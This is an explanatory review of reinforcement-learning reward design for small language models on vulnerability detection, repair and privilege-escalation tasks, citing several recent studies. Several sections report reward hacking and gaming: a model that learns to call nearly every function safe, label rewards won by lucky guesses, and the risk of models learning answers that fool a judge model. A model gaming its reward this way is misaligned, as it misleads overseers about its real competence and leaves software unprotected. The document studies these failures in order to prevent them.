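# Reinforcement learning of small language models on security tasks, and rewards that miss real protection

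## How small models are trained on security tasks, and how a reward can be wrong

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal data or run the attacker's code. People have built tools to find and repair these defects for decades, and researchers now train language models to do the same. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to train on a few graphics processors (GPUs). Most of these small models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

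Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Training needs a great many scores, so each check has to take little compute. It might test whether the model's verdict matches a label, whether a code scanner reports nothing, or whether a known attack no longer works. An attempt can pass all of these checks and still leave the software as easy to attack as before.

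### The tasks

In the simplest task, the model reads a function, often with some of the surrounding code, and predicts whether the function is vulnerable and, if so, what type of flaw it has. Most datasets label the type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard hierarchy in which CWE-787, for instance, means writing past the end of a buffer. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to do this for C and C++ code.

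Locating a flaw is harder, because the model starts from a whole repository. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) gave models of 350 million to 3 billion parameters a description of a CWE category and a read-only terminal, and had them name the vulnerable files. On 500 such tasks, their largest model had an F1 score of 0.223, close to that of OpenAI's far bigger GPT-5.5. F1 combines missed files and wrongly named ones, and a perfect score is 1, so neither model is close to reliable.

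Some small models are trained to repair code by writing a patch for a known flaw. Others are given ordinary programming requests and trained to write code that works and contains no vulnerability. Models can also be trained to attack. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Linux privilege escalation, where the model begins with an ordinary user account on a test machine and has to become root, the account with full control. Models trained on network defence receive alerts from a simulated network while an attacker moves through it, and choose responses such as disconnecting a machine or restoring it from a clean copy.

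### Why small models, and why security rewards are scarce

The main arguments for small models are privacy and cost. A company that sends its source code to an outside service exposes it to that provider's logging and retention, and Vijay and colleagues note that corporate security policy often forbids sharing it. *On the Effectiveness of Instruction-Tuning Local LLMs for Identifying Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) is also motivated by developers' wish to keep unfinished code private. Cost matters because a security agent calls its model many times as it searches. Vijay and colleagues report that a full run of their 500 tasks takes about 15 minutes on one GPU and costs under a dollar, compared with more than a hundred dollars for comparable use of a frontier model. Normann and colleagues estimate that a successful escalation costs about 83 times less with their model than with Anthropic's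 Claude Opus 4.7, and that the savings cover the cost of training after roughly 700 successes. These are the developers' own figures, for narrow tasks. Claude also solved every run within 20 rounds, while Normann and colleagues' model solved 93.3% of them.

Rewards are harder to produce for security tasks than for ordinary programming, where a test suite can score the model's work. Testing a security claim requires the vulnerable version of the program, the libraries it ran with, and usually a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw. Li, Yu and Wang write that execution-based rewards are hard to supply at scale because they depend on particular software versions and because vulnerabilities are generally difficult to reproduce.

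*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 78.9% of the entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, have no public proof of concept (PoC). It also describes a benchmark whose builders went through about 2,500 sources and 448 CVE entries and ended with 23 working exploits. Even when a PoC exists, it may not run. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) traces failed reproductions to PoCs written for specific and often obsolete installations.

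Automation partly relieves the shortage of executable cases. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system of cooperating language models that rebuilt and exploited the vulnerabilities in 428 of 841 recent CVE entries. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), agents reproduced flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on services that need several components and a login. Executable cases are plentiful for memory errors in C and C++. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a much larger model, uses tens of thousands of confirmed cases from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds malformed inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. The shortage therefore mostly affects other kinds of bugs, and a model trained on the cases that are plentiful will mostly practise on crashes.

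### From a base model to a trained one

Small models are usually trained on security tasks in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate answers from a stronger teacher model. Li, Yu and Wang, for example, had DeepSeek-R1 write eight analyses of each piece of code. They had another model compare each analysis with the known facts about the vulnerability, and kept only the cases in which at least one analysis was right.

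A teacher that is shown the solution first rarely fails, but it takes steps that nobody could infer from the evidence, and the student learns to take them too. Li, Yu and Wang also tried giving the teacher the vulnerability's description and the patch. The student trained on those traces reported CVE numbers and vulnerability types unrelated to the code it was given. On their main measure, the student trained on filtered traces from an unaided teacher scored about three times as high. Normann and colleagues found a compatible result in a different task. Their best model learned from 2,000 successful traces, with the full reasoning left in, by a teacher that had seen only what the student would see.

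SFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successes that sometimes occur. SFT alone shows the model only correct answers, which prepares it poorly for telling a vulnerable function from a patched one that differs by a line. It also gives the model no guidance after a mistake the teacher never made. Normann and colleagues' model succeeded within 20 rounds in 40.8% of runs before training, 79.2% after SFT and 93.3% after reinforcement learning.

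The reinforcement learning algorithm in most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with each other, which saves a good deal of memory. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, the reward function scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

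$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight verdicts on one vulnerable function, and a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Two are correct and six are wrong. The mean is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5, so a correct answer lies 1.5 above the mean and a wrong one 0.5 below it. The variance is (2 × 1.5² + 6 × 0.5²)/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.866. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 1.5/0.866, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.5/0.866, about −0.58. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by eight, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); software that divides by seven gives about +1.62 and −0.54.)

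The update applies that one number to every token, or word fragment, of the answer. It raises the probability of each token in the two correct answers and lowers it in the six wrong ones, with a cap on how far a single step can move any of them. *DeepSeekMath* also adds a penalty for drift from a reference copy of the model; Li, Yu and Wang set this penalty to zero. Because every token in an answer shares the same advantage, the update also reinforces a mistaken analysis when it leads to a correct verdict.

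If all eight answers earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that step. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, easy prompts contributed to 5.26 steps per training run on average, and prompts in the hardest class to 2.14. The problem is worse for security data than for most data, because many vulnerabilities are too subtle for a small model to get right even once in eight tries. Li, Yu and Wang tried discarding the cases that their SFT model always or never solved, but performance fell because too little data remained. Too much SFT can also hurt training, because the model stops producing the varied answers that GRPO relies on.

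*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, depending on its difficulty. If one answer scores +1 and the other seven score −1, the successful answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. It would get the same advantage if it scored 0.51 and the others scored 0.50, because the division removes the size of the gap. A reward that is wrong only occasionally, or only slightly, can therefore push the model strongly in the wrong direction.

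### What protection requires

GRPO works with whatever numbers it receives, so the question is what those numbers ought to track. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of automated vulnerability repair, define an effective fix by conditions that also serve as a definition of real protection:

- the patch closes the flaw, on every path by which an attacker could reach it;
- the program's intended behaviour survives;
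- no new flaw appears.

Nong and colleagues give the example of a function that copies a record into a 64-byte buffer and takes the number of bytes to copy from a field that the attacker controls. A stated length of 65,535 makes the function write far past the end of the buffer. The fix adds one line that returns an error if the length exceeds the buffer's size. To protect the program, that line must reject every length over 64 bytes, not just 65,535. It must still let records of up to 64 bytes through, and the early return must not cause new problems, such as skipping a later line that releases a lock.

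The first condition is the hardest to meet. A single input that breaks a program proves it vulnerable, but proving it safe means ruling out all such inputs, which a finite set of tests cannot do for most programs. Attack tasks are therefore much better suited to reinforcement learning than defence tasks. For example, Normann and colleagues' harness puts a random secret in a file that only root can read, so a model that returns the secret has become root. Defence tasks have no comparable check to show that a system can no longer be broken.

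Vulnerability repair typically starts from a single PoC, while ordinary bug fixing can draw on a test suite, according to Li, Shezan and colleagues. In 56 of the 79 papers they reviewed, people checked patches by hand, either as the only method or alongside others. In *SoK*, a separate survey of the same field, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) define a *plausible patch* as one that passes a security check but may still fail to fix the flaw because the check was not thorough. Developers' own patches are also an imperfect standard. Li, Shezan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 12% of security patches were defective: 7% did not fully fix their target and 5% introduced a new problem.

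The same conditions apply to the other defensive tasks, with small changes. Newly written code has to do its job and contain no flaw. A model defending a network has to keep the attacker out while letting users continue their work, so disconnecting every machine is not enough. A model's verdict on whether code is vulnerable protects the code only if someone acts on it, but the model should at least be able to tell the vulnerable version from the repaired one. Li, Yu and Wang count a pair of answers as correct only if the model finds the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the repaired version no longer has it.

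### Where rewards come from

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and sorted rewards into checks by deterministic tools, comparisons with a reference, and scores from a learned model. They class vulnerability detection and repair as tasks where execution is limited or unavailable, so researchers tend to use the last two kinds of reward.

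A **label-match** reward compares the model's answer with a stored one, such as a verdict of vulnerable or safe, a CWE type, or a list of files. It takes almost no compute, but it doesn't check the reasons for the answer, so a model can earn full reward by guessing a common type such as buffer overflow. Finer labels help somewhat. Li, Yu and Wang's CWE reward also accepts a direct parent or child of the recorded type, because the hierarchy often has several defensible names for the same flaw. *Minerva* (2026) applied similar rewards to threat-intelligence work, such as mapping a report to a weakness type or a severity score, and raised average scores on four open models. Gains were clearest on structured tasks that resemble the reward's check, although other tasks also improved.

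**Similarity to a reference patch.** The score rises as the model's patch gets closer to the developer's in wording or program structure. It is computed without running the program, so it doesn't measure how the patched code behaves. In the buffer example, the developer's line returns an error when the length is greater than 64. A patch with "less than" in place of "greater than" would score well because it differs by only one character, yet it rejects nearly all valid records and lets the attack through. A sound repair that rewrites the function in another way scores poorly. Masud and colleagues list two repair systems, PairCode and SecRepair, as cases where textual overlap is used as a substitute for correctness.

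**Static analyser.** Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep examine code without running it and report matches with known dangerous patterns, including some that involve data flow. A reward can count the warnings that remain. This has the advantage of covering paths that no test exercises, but a lack of warnings means only that none of the tool's rules matched. Vijay and colleagues note that such tools rely on predefined patterns, handle new kinds of flaw and unfamiliar codebases poorly, and can be evaded. Evasion matters most in training, since a model that samples thousands of programs will produce some flawed ones that the rules miss. The tool also doesn't check whether the program still does its job, so a model could be rewarded for removing a warning by deleting the copy instruction altogether.

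**Judge model.** A second language model reads the answer and scores it. Li, Yu and Wang use a 120-billion-parameter open model to decide whether the explanation matches the real cause of the flaw, as given in the CVE description, the developer's commit message and the patch. A more detailed version of the score gives a weight of 0.4 to the type of vulnerability, 0.2 to its location and 0.4 to the quality of the reasoning. Unlike a label, a judge can assess whether the model was right for the right reason. However, it only reads text and does not run the program, and any errors in the reference material or in its own judgment affect the reward. Masud and colleagues warn that learned scores are open to exploitation and can drift out of calibration.

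**Execution.** The harness builds the program and runs it. For a patch, the check may require that the program compiles, its tests pass and the known PoC no longer works. This is the strongest evidence of the five, but it covers only the inputs that were tested. If a patch to the example function rejects lengths above 60,000, it stops the PoC, which uses a length of 65,535, but the function is still vulnerable to every length from 65 to 60,000.

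Even for attack tasks, checking a result by running the program needs care. *MiMo-V2.6* trains a model to trigger one particular bug in programs that can crash in dozens of different ways. A common check accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. However, if the developer's patch was incomplete, a valid input crashes both versions and fails the check. Unrelated changes between the versions can also make the check accept a wrong input or reject a valid one. *MiMo-V2.6* instead compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report. This removes the dependence on the patch, but the comparison can't distinguish two bugs that cause the same type of crash at the same location.

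### Four different failures

At least four separate problems can cause a disappointing result, and they need different remedies. Papers on this subject often describe any such result as reward hacking.

*Reward misspecification* occurs when a reward scores a worse outcome as high as a better one, or higher. A reward can be misspecified even if no model has exploited the fault. Normann and colleagues considered a bonus for becoming root in fewer rounds, where a round is one call to the model. A model may issue several commands in one round, so a run with 50 commands in five rounds would earn more than a run with six commands in six rounds. They pointed out this risk, and their final recipe uses a bonus based on measured running time.

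*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises a model's reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a detector is hacking a label-match reward if it has learned to call every unchecked copy a buffer overflow, whatever the surrounding code does, or to answer "safe" every time because that raises its reward. Evidence for hacking has to come from the trained model's outputs, because a flaw in the reward function shows only that hacking is possible.

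*Label noise* means that the rule is sound but some of its data is false. Many datasets mark every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, including functions that the developer only tidied up in the same commit. Nong and colleagues report label accuracy below 60% in widely used collections. GRPO can make this worse. If seven of eight answers correctly call a harmless function safe but the dataset labels it vulnerable, the one wrong answer receives an advantage of +2.65. The opposite error also occurs. A dataset would label the repaired function in the buffer example safe, but that function never compares the stated length with the size of the incoming record. Unless other code guarantees that the two agree, a short record with a false length makes the program read memory it should not.

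*Ordinary overfitting*, in which a model learns features of its training cases that do not carry over to others, can happen even with a perfect reward and perfect labels. Nong and colleagues cite work on older neural detectors that lost more than half their accuracy on realistic code, partly because up to 68% of the pairs of training and test samples were near duplicates. Such a model has memorised functions rather than cheated, and the test did not detect the memorisation.

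These problems can be hard to tell apart in practice. Random label errors mostly slow training down, but a model can learn errors that follow a pattern, and it then behaves just like one that exploits a badly designed reward. Researchers therefore need a different test for each problem. They can run hand-built bad answers through the reward function to check its design, relabel a sample of the data to look for label errors, and test the model on projects or vulnerability types absent from training to see whether it generalizes. To detect reward hacking, Masud and colleagues recommend comparing the training reward with a more faithful measure throughout training and watching for the point where the two diverge. For most vulnerabilities, that measure requires a working environment and a PoC, which the builders of the reward did not have.

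## Controlled comparisons of rewards for finding vulnerabilities

In vulnerability detection, comparing a model's answers on the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function can partly substitute for running the code, and it requires no PoC. Every security fix provides such a pair, and the two versions may differ by a single line. A model that recognizes the flaw will report it only in the vulnerable version, while one that reacts to surface features, such as a call to a risky copying function, will tend to give the same answer for both. Scoring answers in pairs therefore exposes much of the guessing that a count of correct labels hides.

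Li, Yu and Wang used this pairwise test to compare four rewards on one small model. They kept the training data, starting model and algorithm the same and changed only the reward, so the study is close to a controlled experiment.

### Four rewards on one model

Their dataset, OpenVul, holds about 19,500 C and C++ functions from 775 projects, in pairs of vulnerable and patched code. Each function comes with the types and macros it uses and the functions it calls. Li, Yu and Wang stripped out comments, which can give a flaw away, and split the pairs by commit date, so that the model trained on older fixes and faced newer ones in the test. Every run in the comparison started from a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through SFT. The rewards were:

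- **Label reward:** +1 for a correct verdict of vulnerable or safe, and −1 for a wrong one.
- **Type reward:** +1 if the answer names the recorded CWE type or a close relative, and −1 otherwise. For a use-after-free bug (CWE-416), in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, the rule accepts CWE-416 or its parent CWE-825 but not a broad category such as CWE-119.
- **Root-cause reward:** +1 if a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds that the explanation matches the real flaw, and −1 otherwise.
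- **Checklist reward:** before training, GPT-OSS-120B writes a specification for each function, which lists the type of flaw, the code responsible and the condition that triggers it. An answer that misses the flaw scores −0.4. One that gets only the type right scores 0.4, and one that also cites the right code and explains the mechanism scores 1.

The type reward did the most harm. Performance fell sharply during training because the model learned to call nearly every function safe. After several days of reinforcement learning, the label reward also left the model worse at detection than the SFT model it started from. Only the two rewards that used a judge improved the model. Runs with the root-cause reward ended with about 19% of pairs correct, and the best run with the checklist reward ended with 21%.

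### Why the type reward led to silence

A sensible-looking reward can favour a detector that never reports a vulnerability. Suppose that half the functions are vulnerable and half are patched, and that a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. A model that always says "safe" is right half the time, so its average reward is 0.

Now take a model that does report flaws. Let $a$ be the share of vulnerable functions it flags, $c$ the share of those flags that name the right type, and $f$ the share of patched functions it flags by mistake. On vulnerable code it earns +1 with probability $ac$ and −1 otherwise, which averages $2ac - 1$. On patched code it averages $1 - 2f$. Over both halves the average is

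$$\frac{(2ac - 1) + (1 - 2f)}{2} = ac - f$$

If the model flags 60% of vulnerable functions, names the right type in 30% of those flags and raises a false alarm on 40% of patched functions, its average type reward is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.22, which is worse than always answering "safe". Under the label reward the type does not matter, so $c$ is 1 and the same model averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.20. At these flagging rates, the model would have to name the right type in more than two thirds of its flags on vulnerable functions before flagging earned a higher type reward than always answering "safe".

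Small models fall far short of that. Li, Yu and Wang examined 400 answers that the untrained Qwen3-4B gave on vulnerable functions. The model flagged a vulnerability in 138 and named an acceptable type in 16, so $ac$ was 0.04. At that value, a false-alarm rate of just 5% would make reporting nothing the better policy. The SFT model that entered reinforcement learning was presumably better at naming types, but it would have needed to be several times better.

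GRPO probably strengthens the model's tendency not to report vulnerabilities. On a hard vulnerable function, every answer in the group may miss the right vulnerability type, and then the model learns nothing from that function. On the patched version, some answers are "safe" and others are false alarms, so the update favours "safe". Hard functions are common in this data. With eight attempts at each test pair, the SFT model got only 34.6% of pairs right at least once.

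The calculation counts every alarm on patched code as an error, which is an important simplification. In their evaluation, Li, Yu and Wang accept a report of a different flaw in patched code as correct, because a commit that fixes one flaw doesn't prove that the function has no others. Their judge prompts for the root-cause and checklist rewards apply the same rule. For the type reward, they state the rule for evaluation but not for training. If it also applied in training, only alarms that name the type just fixed would count against the model. If 30% of false alarms did so, $f$ would shrink from 0.4 to 0.12 and reporting would average +0.06, so the calculation would not predict a collapse. The collapse they observed fits better with counting every alarm on patched code as an error.

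Under the root-cause reward, the model's average reward is the share of vulnerable functions in which it finds the real flaw, minus the share of patched functions in which it claims the same flaw remains. From the published results, those shares were about 17.3% and 5.4% for the SFT model, so reporting flaws earned an average of about +0.12 from the start. The root-cause reward may have avoided collapse partly because it did not penalize most false alarms, and not only because it checked the model's reasons. A run with the type reward under the same lenient rule for false alarms would separate the two explanations.

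### What the pairwise scores show

Li, Yu and Wang sampled eight answers for each function version in 985 test pairs and had the judge decide whether each identified the real flaw. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs with each outcome and includes DeepSeek-R1, the SFT teacher, for comparison.

| Model | Right on both versions | Flaw found in neither | Flaw reported in both | Wrong on both |
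|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.45 | 87.61 | 1.18 | 3.76 |
| After SFT | 14.95 | 79.70 | 2.39 | 2.97 |
| After SFT and GRPO with the checklist reward | 21.08 | 68.91 | 4.94 | 5.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.55 | 69.37 | 3.48 | 5.61 |

The trained model does nearly three times as well as the untrained one and about as well as its teacher, but 69% of the time it still doesn't find the flaw in either version. In some of these cases, it may have reported a different problem in both versions instead of answering "safe". The judge counts that as a miss in the vulnerable code and accepts it in the patched code.

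The column totals show that after reinforcement learning, the model found the real flaw in 26.0% of its answers on vulnerable code, up from 17.3% after SFT. On patched code, it claimed that the flaw was still present in 10.0% of answers, up from 5.4%. So the model became better at finding flaws, but part of the change was that it became more likely to report a flaw whether or not one was there.

Some of the pairwise successes are also luck. A model that cannot tell the two versions apart and reports the flaw at random in 20% of its answers on each would be right on both versions in 16% of pairs (0.2 × 0.8) and wrong on both in another 16%. Subtracting the last column from the first removes this kind of luck, leaving 3.7 points for the untrained model, 12.0 after SFT and 16.0 after GRPO. Reinforcement learning still helped, though SFT accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

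Li, Yu and Wang also tried placing both versions of a function in the same training batch, hoping the model would learn from the contrast. This raised the pairwise score on the full dataset from 18.77% to 18.90%, too little to mean much. On a smaller, filtered dataset, the gain was about one percentage point.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A label reward can credit a correct verdict even when the model has misidentified the flaw. The untrained model answered on 400 functions, all of them vulnerable, and called 138 vulnerable. In 122 of those answers it named the wrong type, though eight of the 122 still described the real cause. Of the other 16, nine described a cause unrelated to the real flaw. So about 15 of the 138 correct verdicts rested on the actual flaw.

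A label reward would have given all 138 answers the same +1, mostly reinforcing bad analysis. A type reward would have credited 16 answers, more than half of them wrongly, and penalised the eight sound explanations that named another type.

Stronger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a closely related paper from the same group, applied a similar check to 6,560 analyses by DeepSeek-R1. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 5,527 of them, but only about a third of those identified the real cause. Even a text search can earn label rewards. Flawfinder, a tool that searches for the names of risky functions such as `memcpy`, flagged 204 of the 984 vulnerable functions in the *VULPO* test set but pointed to the real flaw in only 16.

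These audits establish that the label reward is misspecified, but they don't show what a model learns from it, because neither audited model had trained on it. For the type reward, there is direct evidence of reward hacking, since the trained model started calling everything safe. For the label reward, the evidence is the drop in the pairwise score, together with Li, Yu and Wang's plausible explanation that lucky guesses misdirected the training.

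### How far to trust the judge

A judge model set the reward in the successful runs and also produced the scores in the table, so its mistakes could inflate both. Li, Yu and Wang manually checked 400 of its decisions on the untrained model's answers and found one error. GPT-4.1 mini, another candidate for the judge, made 59 errors, typically by approving an answer that named a plausible vulnerability type but contained bad reasoning.

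If this sample resembled the one in the label audit, only about 15 of the 400 answers were right, and a judge that rejected everything would have made only about 15 errors. GPT-OSS-120B did better, with one error, but the check included very few correct explanations. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was 15%, which on the same assumption means that most of the answers it approved were wrong. Using it as a reward would therefore have mainly rewarded convincing mistakes.

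The bigger worry is that the model might learn during training to give answers that fool the judge, which a check on an untrained model's answers cannot detect. Li, Yu and Wang therefore had a second model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, score the trained model's answers. It gave a pairwise score of 20.89%, compared with 21.08% from the original judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of one judge. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because both judges are language models that read the same reference material and neither runs the program, so both may well accept the same wrong explanation. Security experts would need to check a sample of the trained model's answers to settle this.

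Li, Yu and Wang acknowledge that their lenient treatment of patched code gives an upper bound on precision, the share of reports that are correct. A detector could attach an unrelated warning to every patched function without lowering its pairwise score. The judge also has instructions to accept extra findings in vulnerable code, so a model could list several candidate flaws and get credit if one of them is right. It would lose reward only if it made the same guess about the repaired version. Developers would have to read all those warnings, so the tool would be much less useful to them than its score implies.

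These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and from C and C++ code, a restriction that Li, Yu and Wang attribute to the cost of training. Their tables give no range from repeated runs. The collapse to "safe" is too large to be noise, but the gap of about two points between the root-cause and checklist rewards could be smaller or larger in another run.

### Why an earlier study reported gains

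Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion about rule-based rewards in *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Their reward scores an answer's format, correctness and reasoning, and dynamically changes the weight of each part to discourage reward hacking. They report consistent gains over both the original models and supervised fine-tuning.

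Li, Yu and Wang trained Qwen3-4B with their own reproduction of this method, which they call MARCO. The trained model got 11.52% of pairs right, above the untrained model's 7.45% but below the 14.95% of their SFT model. It found the real flaw less often than the SFT model (12.9% of answers on vulnerable code, against 17.3%) and less often claimed that a repaired flaw was still present (3.0% against 5.4%).

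Several differences could explain why the same kind of reward looks good in one study and poor in the other. The most obvious is what each study measures. Simoni and colleagues score a yes-or-no verdict, so a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason counts as a success in both their tests and the main part of their reward. Training on verdicts can easily make them more accurate without improving the analysis behind them, in which case both studies would be right about what they measured.

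The test data also differ in difficulty. Simoni and colleagues trained on 80% of DiverseVul, a collection of about 19,000 vulnerable functions and 330,000 others, and tested on the remaining 20%, after balancing the two classes. A vulnerable function and a safe one in this collection can differ in length, purpose and coding style, and any of these can help a model guess the label. OpenVul's pairs remove nearly all such clues. Simoni and colleagues describe DiverseVul's labels as highly precise, while Li, Yu and Wang class them as inaccurate.

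The baselines also differ. Simoni and colleagues describe SFT as training on labelled code snippets, which give a model much less to imitate than the filtered analyses used to train Li, Yu and Wang's SFT model, so the first baseline is easier to beat. The 11.52% figure comes from a competing group's reproduction, because Simoni and colleagues had not released their trained models. *VULPO* reports the same figure and describes the reproduction as a best effort made after its authors' enquiries went unanswered.

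### VULPO: paying for the explanation

*VULPO* keeps the Qwen3-4B backbone and a nearly identical set of pairs, and tries to improve on the judged reward. Like OpenVul, it gives the model the surrounding code as well as the function itself, and one of its examples shows why. A Linux driver called a helper function that formats a name and returns a pointer to it, then used the pointer without checking it. The helper can return a null pointer when memory runs out, but the driver function doesn't show this. Given only the driver function, Qwen3-4B consistently called it safe. Adding the helper's code gave a model the information it needed to find the missing check.

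The reward resembles OpenVul's checklist and uses the same weights. An answer earns marks for location and explanation only if its verdict is correct. When the researchers removed those marks, training became less stable and ended with the worst scores.

*VULPO*'s main addition counters the incentive to stay silent by multiplying the training signal on vulnerable functions by a weight greater than 1. In the earlier calculation, a weight $w$ changes the advantage of reporting over silence from $ac - f$ to $w \cdot ac - f$. With the same example numbers, this advantage becomes positive once $w$ exceeds about 2.2. A separate weight increases the signal on functions that the model rarely gets right. In the paper's tests, too large a weight on vulnerable functions hurt performance.

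With both weights the model got 22.60% of pairs right, against 19.91% with neither. Each weight alone added less than a point. *VULPO* presents the result as slightly better than that of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model more than a hundred times larger, which scored 22.50%. However, the small model was wrong on both versions in 6.24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 1.95%. After the correction for luck, *VULPO*'s model scores 16.4 points, OpenVul's 16.0 and DeepSeek-V3.1 20.6. Most of *VULPO*'s improvement over OpenVul therefore seems to come from reporting more flaws, both real ones and ones that a developer had already fixed.

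A model trained this way could still earn reward with explanations that are only loosely connected to the code. The judge gives half marks for location if the model names the right variable or quotes a large block containing the relevant line, and half marks for reasoning that is vague but not wrong. Suppose a model calls every function safe and points to the nearest check. On a patched function, it might get 0.4 for the verdict, 0.1 for location and 0.2 for reasoning, for a total of 0.7. On a vulnerable one it would get −0.4, so its average would be +0.15 before any weighting. Answering only "safe" would average 0. The trained model did not adopt this strategy, since it found more flaws than before.

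The marks for location have another weakness. For vulnerable code, the reference is the code that the developer's patch removed, but many fixes only add a missing check, like the one-line length check in the buffer example. The judge then has no removed line to compare with and must locate the flaw itself. *VULPO*'s results by vulnerability type suggest that missing checks are hard for models too. Every model did badly on improper access control, where the flaw is often a missing permission check. *VULPO*'s model did best, relative to larger ones, on memory used after release and on race conditions, where the outcome depends on the timing of parallel operations.

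### VulAgentRL: paying for evidence from a program graph

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use no judge model in *Graph Is the Verifier*. Their system, VulAgentRL, converts each project into a code property graph, a map in which every piece of the program is a numbered node and the links show which functions call each other and where data flows. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, queries the graph for a function's callers and callees, then gives a verdict, a CWE type and the numbers of the nodes that support the verdict.

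Such queries matter because much of the evidence lies outside the function. Li, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 examine 138 vulnerable functions, and it judged that 99 could not be classified correctly without other code. The missing code was most often inside a function that the vulnerable one calls.

The reward is

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{type}}$$

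where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ is the F1 overlap between the nodes the model cites and those cited by a teacher, Claude Opus 4.7. If each cites four nodes and two are the same, the overlap is 0.5 and the model gains 0.1. $R_{\text{type}}$ is 1 for the exact CWE type and 0.5 for its direct parent or child, and it applies only to vulnerable functions that the model has flagged.

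This use of the CWE type avoids the problem in OpenVul. A correct warning with the wrong type loses the bonus but still earns 0.6, whereas in OpenVul it would receive −1. With the earlier example numbers, reporting a vulnerability earns about 0.08 more than staying silent, even with no marks for evidence. When Li, Zhang and colleagues added the type bonus to a verdict-only reward, performance rose slightly without any collapse.

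With the verdict-only reward, their model drifted in the opposite direction from OpenVul's collapse, calling both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. They explain this as exploiting the class prior, meaning that the model learns which answer is more common. But on balanced pairs neither answer is more common, and always saying "vulnerable" gets the same reward as always saying "safe". The direction of the drift may therefore depend on biases from SFT or on some imbalance in the training cases. Either way, a verdict reward does little to stop a model from favoring one answer.

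The full reward raised the share of correct pairs from 26.4% after SFT to 37.8%, and the evidence term contributed most of the gain:

| Training | Pairs correct (%) | Accuracy (%) | Queries per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.4 | 54.5 | 7.6 |
| GRPO, verdict only | 27.7 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| GRPO, verdict and type | 28.9 | 58.6 | 4.6 |
| GRPO, verdict, type and evidence | 37.8 | 63.3 | 4.3 |

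These figures are not comparable with OpenVul's, because a pair counts as correct here if both verdicts are right, whatever the model's reasons. Guessing at random on each function would get 25% of pairs right, so the first three rows are close to chance. The dataset has only 1,122 functions in total, so the 1.3-point gain from the verdict-only reward amounts to a pair or two. The jump in the last row is more convincing, and the test used repositories that were absent from training. Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.3% of pairs right with an accuracy of 62.1%, but it was given each function without the graph.

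The paper's title overstates what the graph can do. Node numbers can show exactly whether the model cited the same code as the teacher, but not whether that code proves anything. The filter on the teacher's work required a correct verdict and citations to real nodes near the function, but nobody checked that the cited nodes established the flaw. The teacher also knew the CWE type of each vulnerable function in advance. Because teachers usually cite the copying call and the closest length check, a student could learn to cite those every time and collect part of the evidence reward without working out whether the check is sufficient. The reward ignores the written justification, so a wrong explanation is not penalized. A sound investigation that reached the flaw by a different route might score zero for evidence.

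### Antares: paying for the right file

Antares, the family of very small models from Vijay and colleagues, has a more practical target. Its reward compares the files the model submits at the end of a search with the files known to contain the vulnerability. The model may instead declare that it found no vulnerability. Because the reward depends on the whole search, it can encourage useful habits such as checking a suspicious file before submitting it. Vijay and colleagues report that reinforcement learning did teach the models to search, verify and refine in this way.

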